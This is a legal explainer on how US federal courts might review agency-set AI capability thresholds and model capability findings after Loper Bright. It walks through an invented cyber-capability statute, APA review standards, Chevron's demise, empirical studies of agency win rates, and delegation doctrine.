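# Judicial review of agency-set AI capability thresholds after Loper Bright

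## What is an AI capability threshold, and how does one reach a court?

A capability threshold is the level of measured or assessed ability at which a law begins to impose duties on an AI model's developer. The developer may have to file reports, let outsiders test the model or hold back its release. A legislature can set the threshold in a statute or leave an agency to set it. Either way, somebody has to decide which models have reached it. An agency's decision that a particular model has reached the threshold, or has a dangerous ability, is a capability finding.

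In the United States, a company that objects to an agency's capability threshold, or to a finding about its own model, can ask a federal court to review it. The outcome has been harder to predict since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision ended Chevron deference, the rule that for forty years had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan cited the rules for AI development as an example of what judges would now decide instead of agencies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that Kagan probably overstated the point somewhat, because Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to define a term.

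### Measuring ability or counting operations

Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and is simpler than measuring ability. It serves as a proxy for capability because models tend to become more capable as developers use more operations to train them. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards with little dispute. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, and models that lawmakers meant to catch then fall below it.

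A capability threshold avoids that problem but is much harder to apply. Researchers usually score models on benchmarks, which are standardized sets of tasks or questions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes good benchmarks for general-purpose systems as notoriously difficult to create. A model also has to exist before anyone can score it, so a capability threshold suits a law about release better than a law about training.

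The federal government has tried thresholds based on ability and on compute. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models" and defined the term in two ways. One definition, based on ability, covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The other definition, used only for the reporting duty, was based on compute alone: more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. It would apply until the Commerce Department wrote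 its own technical conditions, which the department was then to update regularly. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. A further order, published on January 31 (Federal Register, 2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under it.

California legislators faced the same choice in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The version that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. After developers and others objected, the state assembly replaced the capability test with a cost floor, so the final bill covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The May text would have covered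 more low-compute models as methods improved, while the final text would have exempted more models as computing got cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure. The federal order gave the Commerce Department more discretion, since the department could have changed what it counted as well as the number.

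Lawmakers leave such numbers to agencies because an agency can revise a number faster than Congress can amend a statute, and can more easily build up technical expertise. In the 1990s, for example, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the figure, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. But a company can challenge an agency's number on grounds that would not be available against an act of Congress.

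### An invented statute and the Administrative Procedure Act

Suppose Congress passes a law covering AI models with "dangerous cyber capability" and puts an agency in charge of it. The agency picks a named set of hacking tasks and announces that a model has the capability if it completes at least 50% of them. It then tests a new model, which completes 52%, and tells the developer that the law's duties apply.

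Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how US federal agencies act and how courts review them, the 50% line is a rule, a general statement that applies to every developer from then on. The finding about the 52% model is an order, a decision that settles one party's position.

To make or change a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final text and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules usually adds months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on sales of AI chips to China. An order needs no public comment, and unless the statute requires a hearing, the agency can issue the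 order about as fast as it can run the test and write up its reasons. That speed matters when developers release new models every few months.

The developer can challenge the rule in court once it is final and affects its business, or wait for the order and challenge both together. Some regulatory statutes prevent the developer from waiting by setting a short deadline for challenges to a rule. In either case, the court normally reviews only the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. A developer with a better study of its own therefore has to submit it to the agency during the comment period or the testing, because a judge may refuse to consider it later. If the agency loses, the usual remedy is vacatur, a court order that cancels the rule or decision. The court can also leave the decision in force while the agency fixes it.

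### What the judges would be asked

How closely a court looks depends on what the argument is about, and there are three possibilities.

The parties may disagree about what the statute means. Section 706 of the APA directs courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", and after Loper Bright a judge does so independently. The court can still give the agency's view respect, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains, but is not bound by it.

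The parties may disagree about what the agency was free to choose. Congress often delegates power to an agency to define a term, fill in details or choose within limits. The judge then determines how far that power extends. Within it, the judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice rationally, which lawyers call arbitrary-and-capricious review.

The parties may also disagree about the facts. The court then decides whether the record supports the agency's finding, without running the benchmark again. In some proceedings, the APA or another statute requires the finding to be supported by substantial evidence, which means evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate, even if others would find differently.

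The developer of the 52% model might first argue that the agency had no power to turn "dangerous cyber capability" into a percentage, or that the words mean something narrower, such as the ability to do damage that an ordinary criminal could not already do. The argument about power is weak if the statute provides that the agency "shall define" the term. Without such a provision, the 50% line may be only the agency's own reading of the statute, and the court will choose the better of that reading and the developer's.

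The agency must also explain why it set the threshold at 50% rather than 40% or 70%. Its reasons have to tie the figure to the harm Congress was worried about, for example through evidence that models scoring above half can break into a company's network without help. The agency does not have to prove that danger begins at exactly half the tasks, since no experiment could show that, but a round number without support would be easy to challenge.

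The developer could also challenge the test. It might argue that the tasks are puzzles from hacking competitions and bear little resemblance to an attack on a defended system, or that some of them had circulated online, so the model had seen the answers in training and its score partly reflects memory. These arguments accept the agency's power and even its 50% threshold, but deny that the percentage measures what the statute is about.

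The last issue is the result, which exceeds the threshold by only two percentage points. If the set holds 200 tasks, the threshold is 100 and the model solved 104. If those 200 are treated as a random sample of all the cyber tasks that might matter, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so the model's underlying ability could be anywhere from 45% to 59%. The set would need roughly 2,400 tasks for a two-point gap to exceed the margin of error. But the agency can reasonably answer that its rule refers to half of the named tasks, and the model solved more than half of them. The developer would have a stronger argument if it showed that the score varies between runs, or that the testers allowed more attempts or better tools than the rule provided for.

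These arguments lead to different outcomes if they succeed. A developer that overturns a test result frees only the model tested, and the agency can test it again. If the court rejects the number or the test, the agency may need a year to gather evidence and write better reasons. If the court holds that the agency had no authority to set a percentage, the threshold no longer binds any developer, and only Congress can restore it. So a trade association would probably challenge the agency's authority first, while a single company with a release date might settle for whichever argument gets a quick ruling.

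Much of the argument in a case is often over which of the three kinds of dispute it involves. Suppose the 52% model refuses almost every hacking request from the public because its developer trained it to, but the agency tested a version without those refusals. The parties might then disagree about whether the model has a dangerous cyber capability. Executive Order 14110 expressly counted models even if they reached users with safeguards, but the invented statute doesn't address the point. The developer would call this a question of meaning, which the judge alone decides. The agency would say it had merely applied a statutory term to the facts, and it could cite two Supreme Court cases from before the APA. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Court let stand an agency's decision on whether a coal-burning railroad counted as a coal "producer", and in *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944), it accepted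 the labor board's view that newsboys were "employees". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Loper Bright majority explained both as cases in which applying the term was closely bound up with the agency's factfinding. The majority did not treat them as support for a general duty to defer, so how much they would help the agency is open to argument.

### Federal powers in December 2026

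No federal statute yet gives an agency the power described in the example. There are only an executive order, some older general powers and a number of bills.

The closest thing to a federal capability finding comes from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing. An analysis in Just Security noted that the order could hardly have imposed such licensing, because it invokes no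 statute that would support a permit system and courts would quickly stop one without a plausible statutory basis.

The threshold is hard to examine from outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order did not define "covered frontier model." A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the administration had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

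Observers disagree about whether companies can really decline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The center is an advocacy group, but others also see the arrangement as a licensing system, and a developer might one day ask a court to treat it as one. Formally, a company has no obligations when its model crosses the NSA's threshold, so it has little to sue over. The White House's September accord with six companies did not change that. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

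The government can also apply its general powers to a single model. In June it made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, through what Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

Congress has worked on several AI bills but has not finished any. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals as of December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any of them could produce a dispute like the one over the 52% model. The European Union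 already has a binding scheme. The European Commission can place a named model in a regulated class, and the EU's own courts can review that decision.

Few courts anywhere have ruled on an AI capability finding, so predictions about American judges rest mostly on analogies to other technical thresholds. One of the nearer analogies is a 2010 Department of Energy rule that defined "small electric motors", a term in a federal energy statute, as those from a quarter of a horsepower to three. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything over one horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the department under Chevron and upheld the rule. The statute told the department to set standards for small motors but never expressly told it to define them, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that the department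 would have a harder time winning today. "Dangerous" is imprecise in the same way as "small", and an agency that puts a number on either word faces the same objection that it lacks the authority to do so. The analogy is weaker on measurement, because engineers agree on how to measure horsepower but there is no equally settled way to measure what an AI model can do to a computer network.

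## What did Loper Bright change, and what did it leave alone?

Until Loper Bright was decided in June 2024, federal agencies often had the final say on what an unclear statute meant. Judges now decide that, so an agency that sets an AI capability threshold can no longer count on a court deferring to its reading of the statute. The ruling did not change how courts review the agency's factual findings or policy choices, and Congress can still give an agency the authority to make a decision itself.

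### Chevron's two steps

The old rule, Chevron deference, took its name from a 1984 case about air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, states had to require a permit from anyone building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution. The Act did not make clear whether a source was each piece of polluting equipment or the whole plant. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, which let a company alter its equipment without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Supreme Court upheld the choice and set out a two-step test for reviewing an agency's interpretation of a statute it administers.

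At the first step, a court used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court went on to the second step and had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the words differently. The agency could later switch to another permissible reading and receive deference again. Courts justified this deference by presuming that when Congress left a gap in a statute that an agency would administer, it wanted the agency to fill the gap.

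Under this test, the agency with the invented statute on "dangerous cyber capability" would have had a fairly strong case. A judge would probably have found "dangerous" ambiguous, then considered only whether the agency could reasonably read it to mean completing half of a named set of hacking tasks.

Chevron mostly covered readings that an agency had adopted after public comment or a formal hearing, and it did not cover questions of great economic and political significance. It also never concerned standards that an agency set under an express grant of power, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). In practice, it mattered only when a court disagreed with the agency's reading but considered it reasonable. The Supreme Court last deferred under Chevron in 2016, but the lower courts kept applying it until Loper Bright ended it, so the Congressional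 Research Service expected the decision to have much more effect in those courts.

### The herring boats and section 706

The case that ended Chevron concerned who pays for observers on fishing boats. A 1976 federal fisheries law, as later amended, lets the government require boats to carry observers who collect conservation data. It requires three groups to pay for the observers, and for two of them it caps the fees at 2% or 3% of the value of the catch. It has no provision requiring Atlantic herring boats to pay. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service nevertheless approved a rule requiring herring boats to hire an observer for some trips if the government did not supply one. The agency estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut a boat owner's annual returns by as much as a fifth.

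Several family businesses sued. The federal appeals court in Washington found the statute not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency at Chevron's second step. In a companion case, the appeals court in Boston also upheld the rule, but did not make clear which step it relied on. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only one question, whether to overrule or clarify Chevron. It did not decide whether herring boats have to pay, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts.

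Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. He argued mainly from the text of section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to decide legal questions but sets no deferential standard for doing so. The same section does set deferential standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and its findings in formal proceedings. Roberts reasoned that Congress would have written such a standard for legal questions too if it had wanted judges to defer on them. He also relied on history. In the majority's account, courts before 1946 gave weight to the executive branch's view of a statute but made the decision themselves.

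The opinion then rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress, by leaving a statute ambiguous, meant for the agency to resolve the ambiguity. Congress may simply have failed to foresee a question or been unable to settle it. Courts also resolve ambiguous statutes in cases that involve no agency, without treating the ambiguity as a grant of power. In the majority's view, every statute has a single best meaning, which the court must find. Because a reading is not permissible "if it is not the best," a court can no longer accept an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable.

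The government defended Chevron partly by arguing that agencies know their subjects better than judges do. Roberts replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions, and that judges get help from the parties, outside briefs and the agency. An AI regulator therefore can't win an argument about the meaning of its statute simply by showing that the subject is difficult.

The majority said that earlier court decisions upholding agency actions under Chevron remain binding precedents. To have one overruled, a challenger needs a special justification beyond the decision's reliance on Chevron. The 2011 decision on small electric motors presumably remains binding for that reason. AI regulators have no comparable set of past decisions in their favor.

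Loper Bright rests on a statute, the APA, rather than on the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service therefore lists restoring Chevron by statute as one of Congress's options. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote separately that Chevron deference also violates the Constitution. If the Court adopted that view, Congress could not restore Chevron by statute.

### The discretion that agencies keep

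In the passage most useful to an AI regulator, Roberts accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, and he described three ways Congress does this.

Some statutes expressly let the agency define a term. The U.S. Supreme Court gave two examples in a footnote in Loper Bright. One is a labor law that exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services" to people who cannot care for themselves, with those terms defined by the Secretary of Labor's regulations. The other requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when a nuclear facility or activity contains a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the commission's regulations define it. The nuclear provision is only an analogy, but it closely resembles what an AI law might contain. It ties a reporting duty to a technical danger and lets the regulator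 decide what counts as one, and a drafter could copy the wording almost unchanged.

Congress may also empower an agency to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme, or may limit the agency with a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Court took the first phrase from an 1825 decision. The Clean Air Act is an example of the flexible wording. It directs the EPA to regulate certain power plant emissions if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

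Whether a statute contains such a grant is a legal question, so the judge decides it without deferring to the agency. If the statute lets the agency define "dangerous cyber capability", the developer could challenge the choice of 50% over 40% only as irrational. If it doesn't, the outcome would depend largely on whether "dangerous" gives the agency discretion as "appropriate" does. The agency could argue that applying either word requires judgment. The developer could answer that "appropriate" lets an official decide what to do, while "dangerous" describes a property that a model either has or lacks.

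Courts also still review agencies' factual findings and policy choices under the APA's deferential standards. The majority could hardly have weakened those standards, because its reading of section 706 relied on the fact that the section prescribes deference for facts and policy but not for law. Robin Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, uses water pollution to show how courts might separate legal questions from factual and policy ones. The Clean Water Act requires some polluters to meet limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable". Courts may decide what that phrase means, but the EPA still decides which equipment in each industry fits the description, and courts review that choice deferentially. Similarly, a judge might decide what "dangerous cyber capability" means and still leave the agency to determine which test results show it.

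### Respect for an agency's reading

Courts still give some weight to an agency's view of what a statute means. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court described agency interpretations as a body of experience and informed judgment that courts may consult. An interpretation's weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Under this approach, known as Skidmore respect, an interpretation can persuade a judge but never binds one. In Loper Bright, the Court endorsed this approach and added that an interpretation may be especially useful if the agency issued it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since.

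Roberts also wrote in the opinion that an agency's reading may be "especially informative" to the extent that it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, which could help an AI agency. Suppose the agency reads "dangerous" to cover any model that can break into an ordinary company network without human help. That reading rests partly on evidence about how networks fail and what intruders do next, and a judge has good reason to listen to the agency about that evidence. But the reading is also partly a choice about what the word means, on which the agency has no special authority.

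Consistency could be harder to show, because a capability threshold needs frequent revision as models and tests change. A developer could present each revision as evidence that the agency has no settled view of the statute. The agency's best reply would be that it still interprets the statute the same way and has changed only the score that corresponds to that interpretation. That reply would be more convincing if the agency had explained from the beginning how the score relates to the danger.

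Judges disagree about how Skidmore applies after Loper Bright. In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, James Goodwin and Holm (2026) found that some courts treat it as one optional tool among many, while a few seem to think they must apply it in every case. Others reserve it for questions involving special expertise. A handful have counted Skidmore's factors against the agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* describes similar uncertainty in the Ninth and Fifth Circuits, which lets each side argue for the version that favors it.

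Scholars are divided as well. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) distinguish an "educational" Skidmore, which treats the agency's view as useful information, from a "deferential" one, which gives the agency's legal reading extra weight because it is the agency's. They consider the deferential version unlawful, for much the same reasons the Court gave for abandoning Chevron, but acknowledge that most scholars are moving the other way. The Supreme Court's later decisions have done little to help agencies. In *Seven County* (2025), it confirmed that courts review an agency's interpretation of a statute afresh. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, conclude from that term's cases that the Court now gives respect mainly to interpretations that are old or consistent. Mulvey was counsel for the herring companies and has an interest in a narrow reading of Skidmore, but the conclusion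 fits the emphasis in Roberts's opinion.

A prison case shows how modest the effect can be. A federal court in Minnesota considered whether a prisoner serving several sentences at once could earn credits toward early release when only some of the crimes qualified. The Bureau of Prisons read the statute to exclude such prisoners altogether. As Craig recounts, the judge agreed, but reached that conclusion first from another part of the criminal code, which treats multiple sentences as a single term, and then used the bureau's experience as further support.

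### Kagan's dissent and the replies to it

Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that section 706 does not settle whether courts should defer to agencies. The section directs courts to decide legal questions but does not specify how closely they must review an agency's reading, and a judge who rules that the reading is reasonable has also decided a legal question. Kagan noted that elsewhere in the same section, Congress said so when it wanted courts to start from scratch. She also pointed out that Congress had legislated for forty years knowing about Chevron and had almost never told courts not to apply it.

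Kagan argued more broadly that agencies are better placed than judges to answer the questions that statutes leave open. Her examples included when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs, whether one population of western gray squirrels is "distinct" from the others, and how much aircraft noise is compatible with the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon. Dictionaries do not help much with these questions. Answering them takes scientific knowledge, experience running the program, or a choice between competing goods, and she thought agencies had the advantage in all three. She predicted that courts would now play "a commanding role" across federal regulation, and asked, as one example, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

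"Dangerous cyber capability" would fit easily into Justice Kagan's list of examples. But several replies suggest that she overstated the change. Chevron decided relatively few cases, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance argued, and it was never the source of an agency's power under an express delegation. The Institute for Law & AI gave the same answer to her remark about AI. Courts might even decide some of her examples the same way today, because they could find that Congress had left the agency discretion over a phrase like "substantial restoration of the natural quiet".

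The squirrel example is harder to resolve because deciding whether one population is "distinct" means applying a statutory word to particular facts. Kagan argued that agencies and courts often work out what a word means by applying it in this way. She wrote that she would be glad if the majority meant to let judges defer whenever law and fact are mixed, because much of Chevron would survive, but she doubted that the majority meant this. The majority did not clearly answer her. It described the deferential decisions from the 1940s as closely tied to their facts, then added that courts of the time had been far from consistent even in cases of that kind. A dispute over whether a particular model has a "dangerous" ability would raise the same unsettled question.

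Kagan's warning applies most strongly when an agency tries to regulate AI under a statute that predates AI. Congress could not have expressly delegated a question it had never considered, so the agency would have to rely on general language, which is where Chevron used to help. But the drafters of a new AI statute know the rule that courts will apply and can include an express delegation.

### How agencies have fared since

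Craig, a law professor at the University of Kansas, made the first detailed count of outcomes. She collected decisions that cited Loper Bright in its first six months, from June 28 to December 27, 2024. Her sample includes all 111 such decisions from the federal appeals courts, as well as 121 from the federal trial courts, 10 from the Supreme Court and 28 from state courts. For the trial courts, she used labels in the legal database Westlaw to select decisions that seriously discussed the case, leaving out about 150 that mentioned it only in passing. She then sorted the federal decisions by the kind of government action at issue and by result.

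Courts ruled against new rules in 31 of 37 direct challenges (83.8%). They issued 16 preliminary injunctions or stays, cancelled a rule in whole or part 13 times, and remanded two. Agency orders, which include permits and enforcement actions, did much better. Courts upheld 54 of 76 (71%) and found the other 22 partly or wholly invalid. The government won 62.8% of all civil cases.

Craig suggests that the gap exists because most orders apply a law in the ordinary course of business, whereas new rules more often change how the agency uses the law. Courts framed their decisions in terms of the agency's basic authority 18 times when reviewing new rules and only five times when reviewing orders.

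Goodwin and Holm's later count covers the first 14 months and includes 91 lower-court cases that engaged with the substance of Loper Bright. It was published in June 2026 by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. Agencies won 57% of the cases, but the results varied greatly with how the court reached its answer.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Share won |
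|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading, using Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Skidmore made almost no difference to the results, but agencies won nearly every case in which the court found that they had discretion. For comparison, Goodwin and Holm cite a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, in which agencies won about 77% of cases under Chevron and 56% under Skidmore. The end of Chevron therefore appears to have lowered agencies' win rate by roughly 20 percentage points.

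The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the cases aren't a random sample. Companies and states decide which agency actions to challenge, prefer weak ones, and can often choose the court. All the trial courts that Craig lists as blocking new rules at a preliminary stage sat in southern or midwestern states, and four of the rulings came from Texas. Most rules are never challenged in court, so the failure rate could be high among challenged rules but low among all rules. Agencies also adapt. If they stop issuing legally risky rules, their win rate could recover even if the law had become no more favorable to them.

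Both counts also include only cases that cite Loper Bright. A judge who upholds a technical finding under the ordinary deferential standards may have no reason to cite it, so the counts probably miss many of the cases most like a dispute over a test score.

Some of the agency losses Craig counts had little to do with Chevron. At least six of the preliminary rulings concerned rules on gender identity, and several of those dealt with a single Education Department rule that she thinks would have failed in those courts anyway. In a firearms case, the appeals court ruled against the agency without deciding what the statute meant. One of the two remands only required a trial court to reconsider, without deference, a rule on pension investments that it had upheld. Craig writes that many of the rules would have been vulnerable before Loper Bright. To isolate the decision's effect, a researcher would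 need to know how the same judges would have decided these cases under Chevron.

The table's categories are also not independent of the results. A judge who thinks an agency has gone too far is likely to call the statute clear, while a judge inclined to uphold the agency may be more willing to find that Congress gave it discretion. The 16 wins out of 18 under express delegations are consistent with the opinion, but 18 cases sorted after the fact can't establish that an express delegation gives an agency an 89% chance of winning, or measure how much a statute's wording matters.

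Craig's figures call for the same caution when forecasting how courts would treat AI rules and orders. Taken literally, they imply that the 50% threshold, which is a rule, would be much more vulnerable than the finding about the 52% model, which is an order. But many of the orders in her sample were routine immigration decisions under long-established law, and many of the rules that failed stretched old statutes to new purposes. A threshold issued under a new AI act would carry out a recent instruction from Congress. The case in her sample closest to a capability finding is perhaps the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *China Unicom*. The court upheld a Federal Communications Commission order that revoked, on grounds of national security and trustworthiness, a Chinese company's permission to offer telephone services. The statute did not mention revoking permissions, but the judges held that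 the authority to grant them implied the power to revoke them.

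## When has Congress let the agency set the threshold?

An agency that sets a numerical threshold for "dangerous cyber capability" has to show that Congress let it choose the number. Since Loper Bright, judges look for that permission in the words that give the agency its power to act, because the vagueness of "dangerous" is no longer enough to establish it.

### From "as defined by the Secretary" to silence

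Some statutes instruct an agency to define a particular term, and others don't mention rules at all. *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) sorts statutory wording between these extremes into types and proposes how courts should treat each.

In a specific delegation, Congress names the subject on which it wants rules. The plainest wording is "as defined by the Secretary," but it can be much looser. One very broad tax provision lets the Treasury write whatever rules it needs to work out the tax of companies that file a joint return, though Congress still chose the topic. The Endangered Species Act is a closer analogy to a capability finding. It requires officials to determine whether a species is endangered or threatened because of any of five listed causes, using only the best available scientific and commercial data. An AI statute could require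 a determination about a model in much the same form.

A general delegation lets an agency make rules without specifying their subject. The Clean Water Act, for example, lets the head of the EPA "prescribe such regulations as are necessary to carry out his functions". Such clauses usually appear among a statute's administrative provisions, well away from the duties it imposes. Hickman and Wildermuth argue that when an agency relies on such a clause, the court should interpret the statute independently and give the agency's view no more than Skidmore respect. They point out that every delegation the Supreme Court cited in Loper Bright was narrower. They also cite two early decisions on a margarine law. In 1892 the Court refused to let the government punish someone for breaking a rule issued under the law's general clause, but five years later it allowed punishment under a specific clause.

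Some delegations are hybrids that use general wording in a section on a particular subject. The Clean Air Act's "appropriate and necessary" is arguably one, since it appears in a provision about power plant emissions. Hickman and Wildermuth would treat hybrids like specific delegations. On their approach, the same sentence could give an AI agency discretion if it appeared in the section on dangerous models, and none if it appeared at the back of the act.

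This scheme is only a proposal. As the paper acknowledges, the Loper Bright opinion does not recognize general delegations as a category or indicate how to treat them. The paper also leaves agency orders for later work, so its argument applies more directly to the 50% line than to the finding about the 52% model. Some judges may be harsher on general clauses. In 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the Federal Trade Commission's ban on noncompete agreements because it concluded that the general clause behind the ban did not authorize binding rules of that kind.

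### Can Congress delegate without saying so?

Scholars disagree about whether a delegation can still be implicit. Hickman and Wildermuth think Loper Bright ended implicit delegation as a separate category, at least for rules. The majority called Chevron's presumption a fiction, and a judge would find it hard to fix the boundaries of a power that Congress never wrote down.

Thomas Merrill of Columbia Law School reads the decision more generously. *The Demise of Deference* (Merrill 2024) treats delegation as one of several interpretive principles that courts must now apply, alongside respect for persuasive readings and for old or consistent ones. The judge asks whether the statute gives the agency discretion to adopt a reasonable interpretation, and Merrill thinks a statute can do this without saying so explicitly. *Chevron's Legacy* (Sohoni 2025) adds that none of the statutes cited in Loper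 Bright contains a set formula for delegating, so courts can hardly insist on one. Merrill expects the results to depend more on judges' attitudes than on the mechanics of the test.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Merrill and Sohoni accept that ambiguity alone is no longer enough, and Hickman and Wildermuth accept very loose grants of authority as long as Congress identified the subject. They disagree about statutes that leave a key term undefined and have only a general rulemaking clause. An AI act could easily take that form if its sponsors could not agree on a definition.

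Goodson (2024) argues in *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference* that Loper Bright ended deference on ambiguous words but left discretion under open-ended ones intact. Ambiguous words, such as "stationary source" in the Chevron case, have a few possible meanings, and a judge can pick one. Open-ended words, such as "reasonable" or "feasible", have possible meanings that nobody can list, and Congress uses them because it wants an official to exercise judgment. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, had drawn the same distinction in a 2016 article.

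"Dangerous" fits neither group well. Danger comes in degrees, and no dictionary gives a cut-off, which makes the word look open-ended. But a judge could list a few possible meanings, such as able to do any harm, able to do serious harm, or able to do harm that people could not already do, and choose among them as with "stationary source". Goodson allows for a gray area where the answer depends on context. The agency would have a stronger case if the surrounding text called for official judgment, for example by applying to models that the Secretary "finds" to be dangerous.

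### Small electric motors today

The 2011 decision on small electric motors shows how far an agency could once go without any power to define a term. Congress had itself defined these motors in 1992 as general-purpose, single-speed induction motors built in a "two-digit frame number series" under a 1987 manual from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association. The definition gives no horsepower limit. Congress also told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for those motors where standards would be feasible, economically justified and likely to save significant energy.

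The association, which had published the manual, lost its challenge because under Chevron the department's three-horsepower limit only had to rest on a permissible reading of the statute.

If the case were new, a court would start with what Congress delegated. The department has discretion over which small motors need standards, and could leave some out because the savings would not justify the cost. But that discretion covers only motors that are already "small", so the department cannot use it to enlarge the class. The court would read the definition and the manual independently, probably with evidence of how engineers used the terms in 1992. It would give the department's reading some respect because of the department's technical knowledge, though perhaps not much, since the department settled on that reading more than a decade after Congress wrote the definition.

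The department might still win. The judges in 2011 never had to decide which reading was better, so their decision is poor evidence of how a court would answer that question. The department would now have to persuade the court that motors of two or three horsepower actually fall within the definition.

An AI agency could be in the same position. Congress might give it wide discretion over what to require of dangerous models, including tests, security measures and delays, but no discretion to decide which models are dangerous. A developer seeking to avoid the act would then dispute the definition of a dangerous model rather than the requirements.

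### Salary as a stand-in for job duties

Overtime law is a better guide to what happens when Congress lets an agency define a term. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires overtime pay but exempts people who work in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity", as the Labor Department defines and delimits those terms by regulation. The exemption for companionship services, which the Supreme Court cited in Loper Bright as an express delegation, also uses the verbs "define" and "delimit".

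The exemption describes a kind of work and does not mention pay, but the department has also required a minimum salary since 1938. Employers owe overtime to any employee who earns less, whatever the job involves. In 2019 the department raised the minimum from $455 a week to $684. Robert Mayfield, who runs 13 fast-food restaurants in Austin, sued. He argued that the department could define the exemption only by job duties, and did not object to the amount itself.

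The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against Mayfield in September 2024. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod's opinion in *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (2024) starts with the verbs "define" and "delimit." A definition can combine different characteristics, as "bachelor" combines sex and marital status, and to delimit is to set a boundary. Elrod also thought that words like "executive" suggest a status that normally comes with higher pay, so salary could reasonably serve as a proxy for duties.

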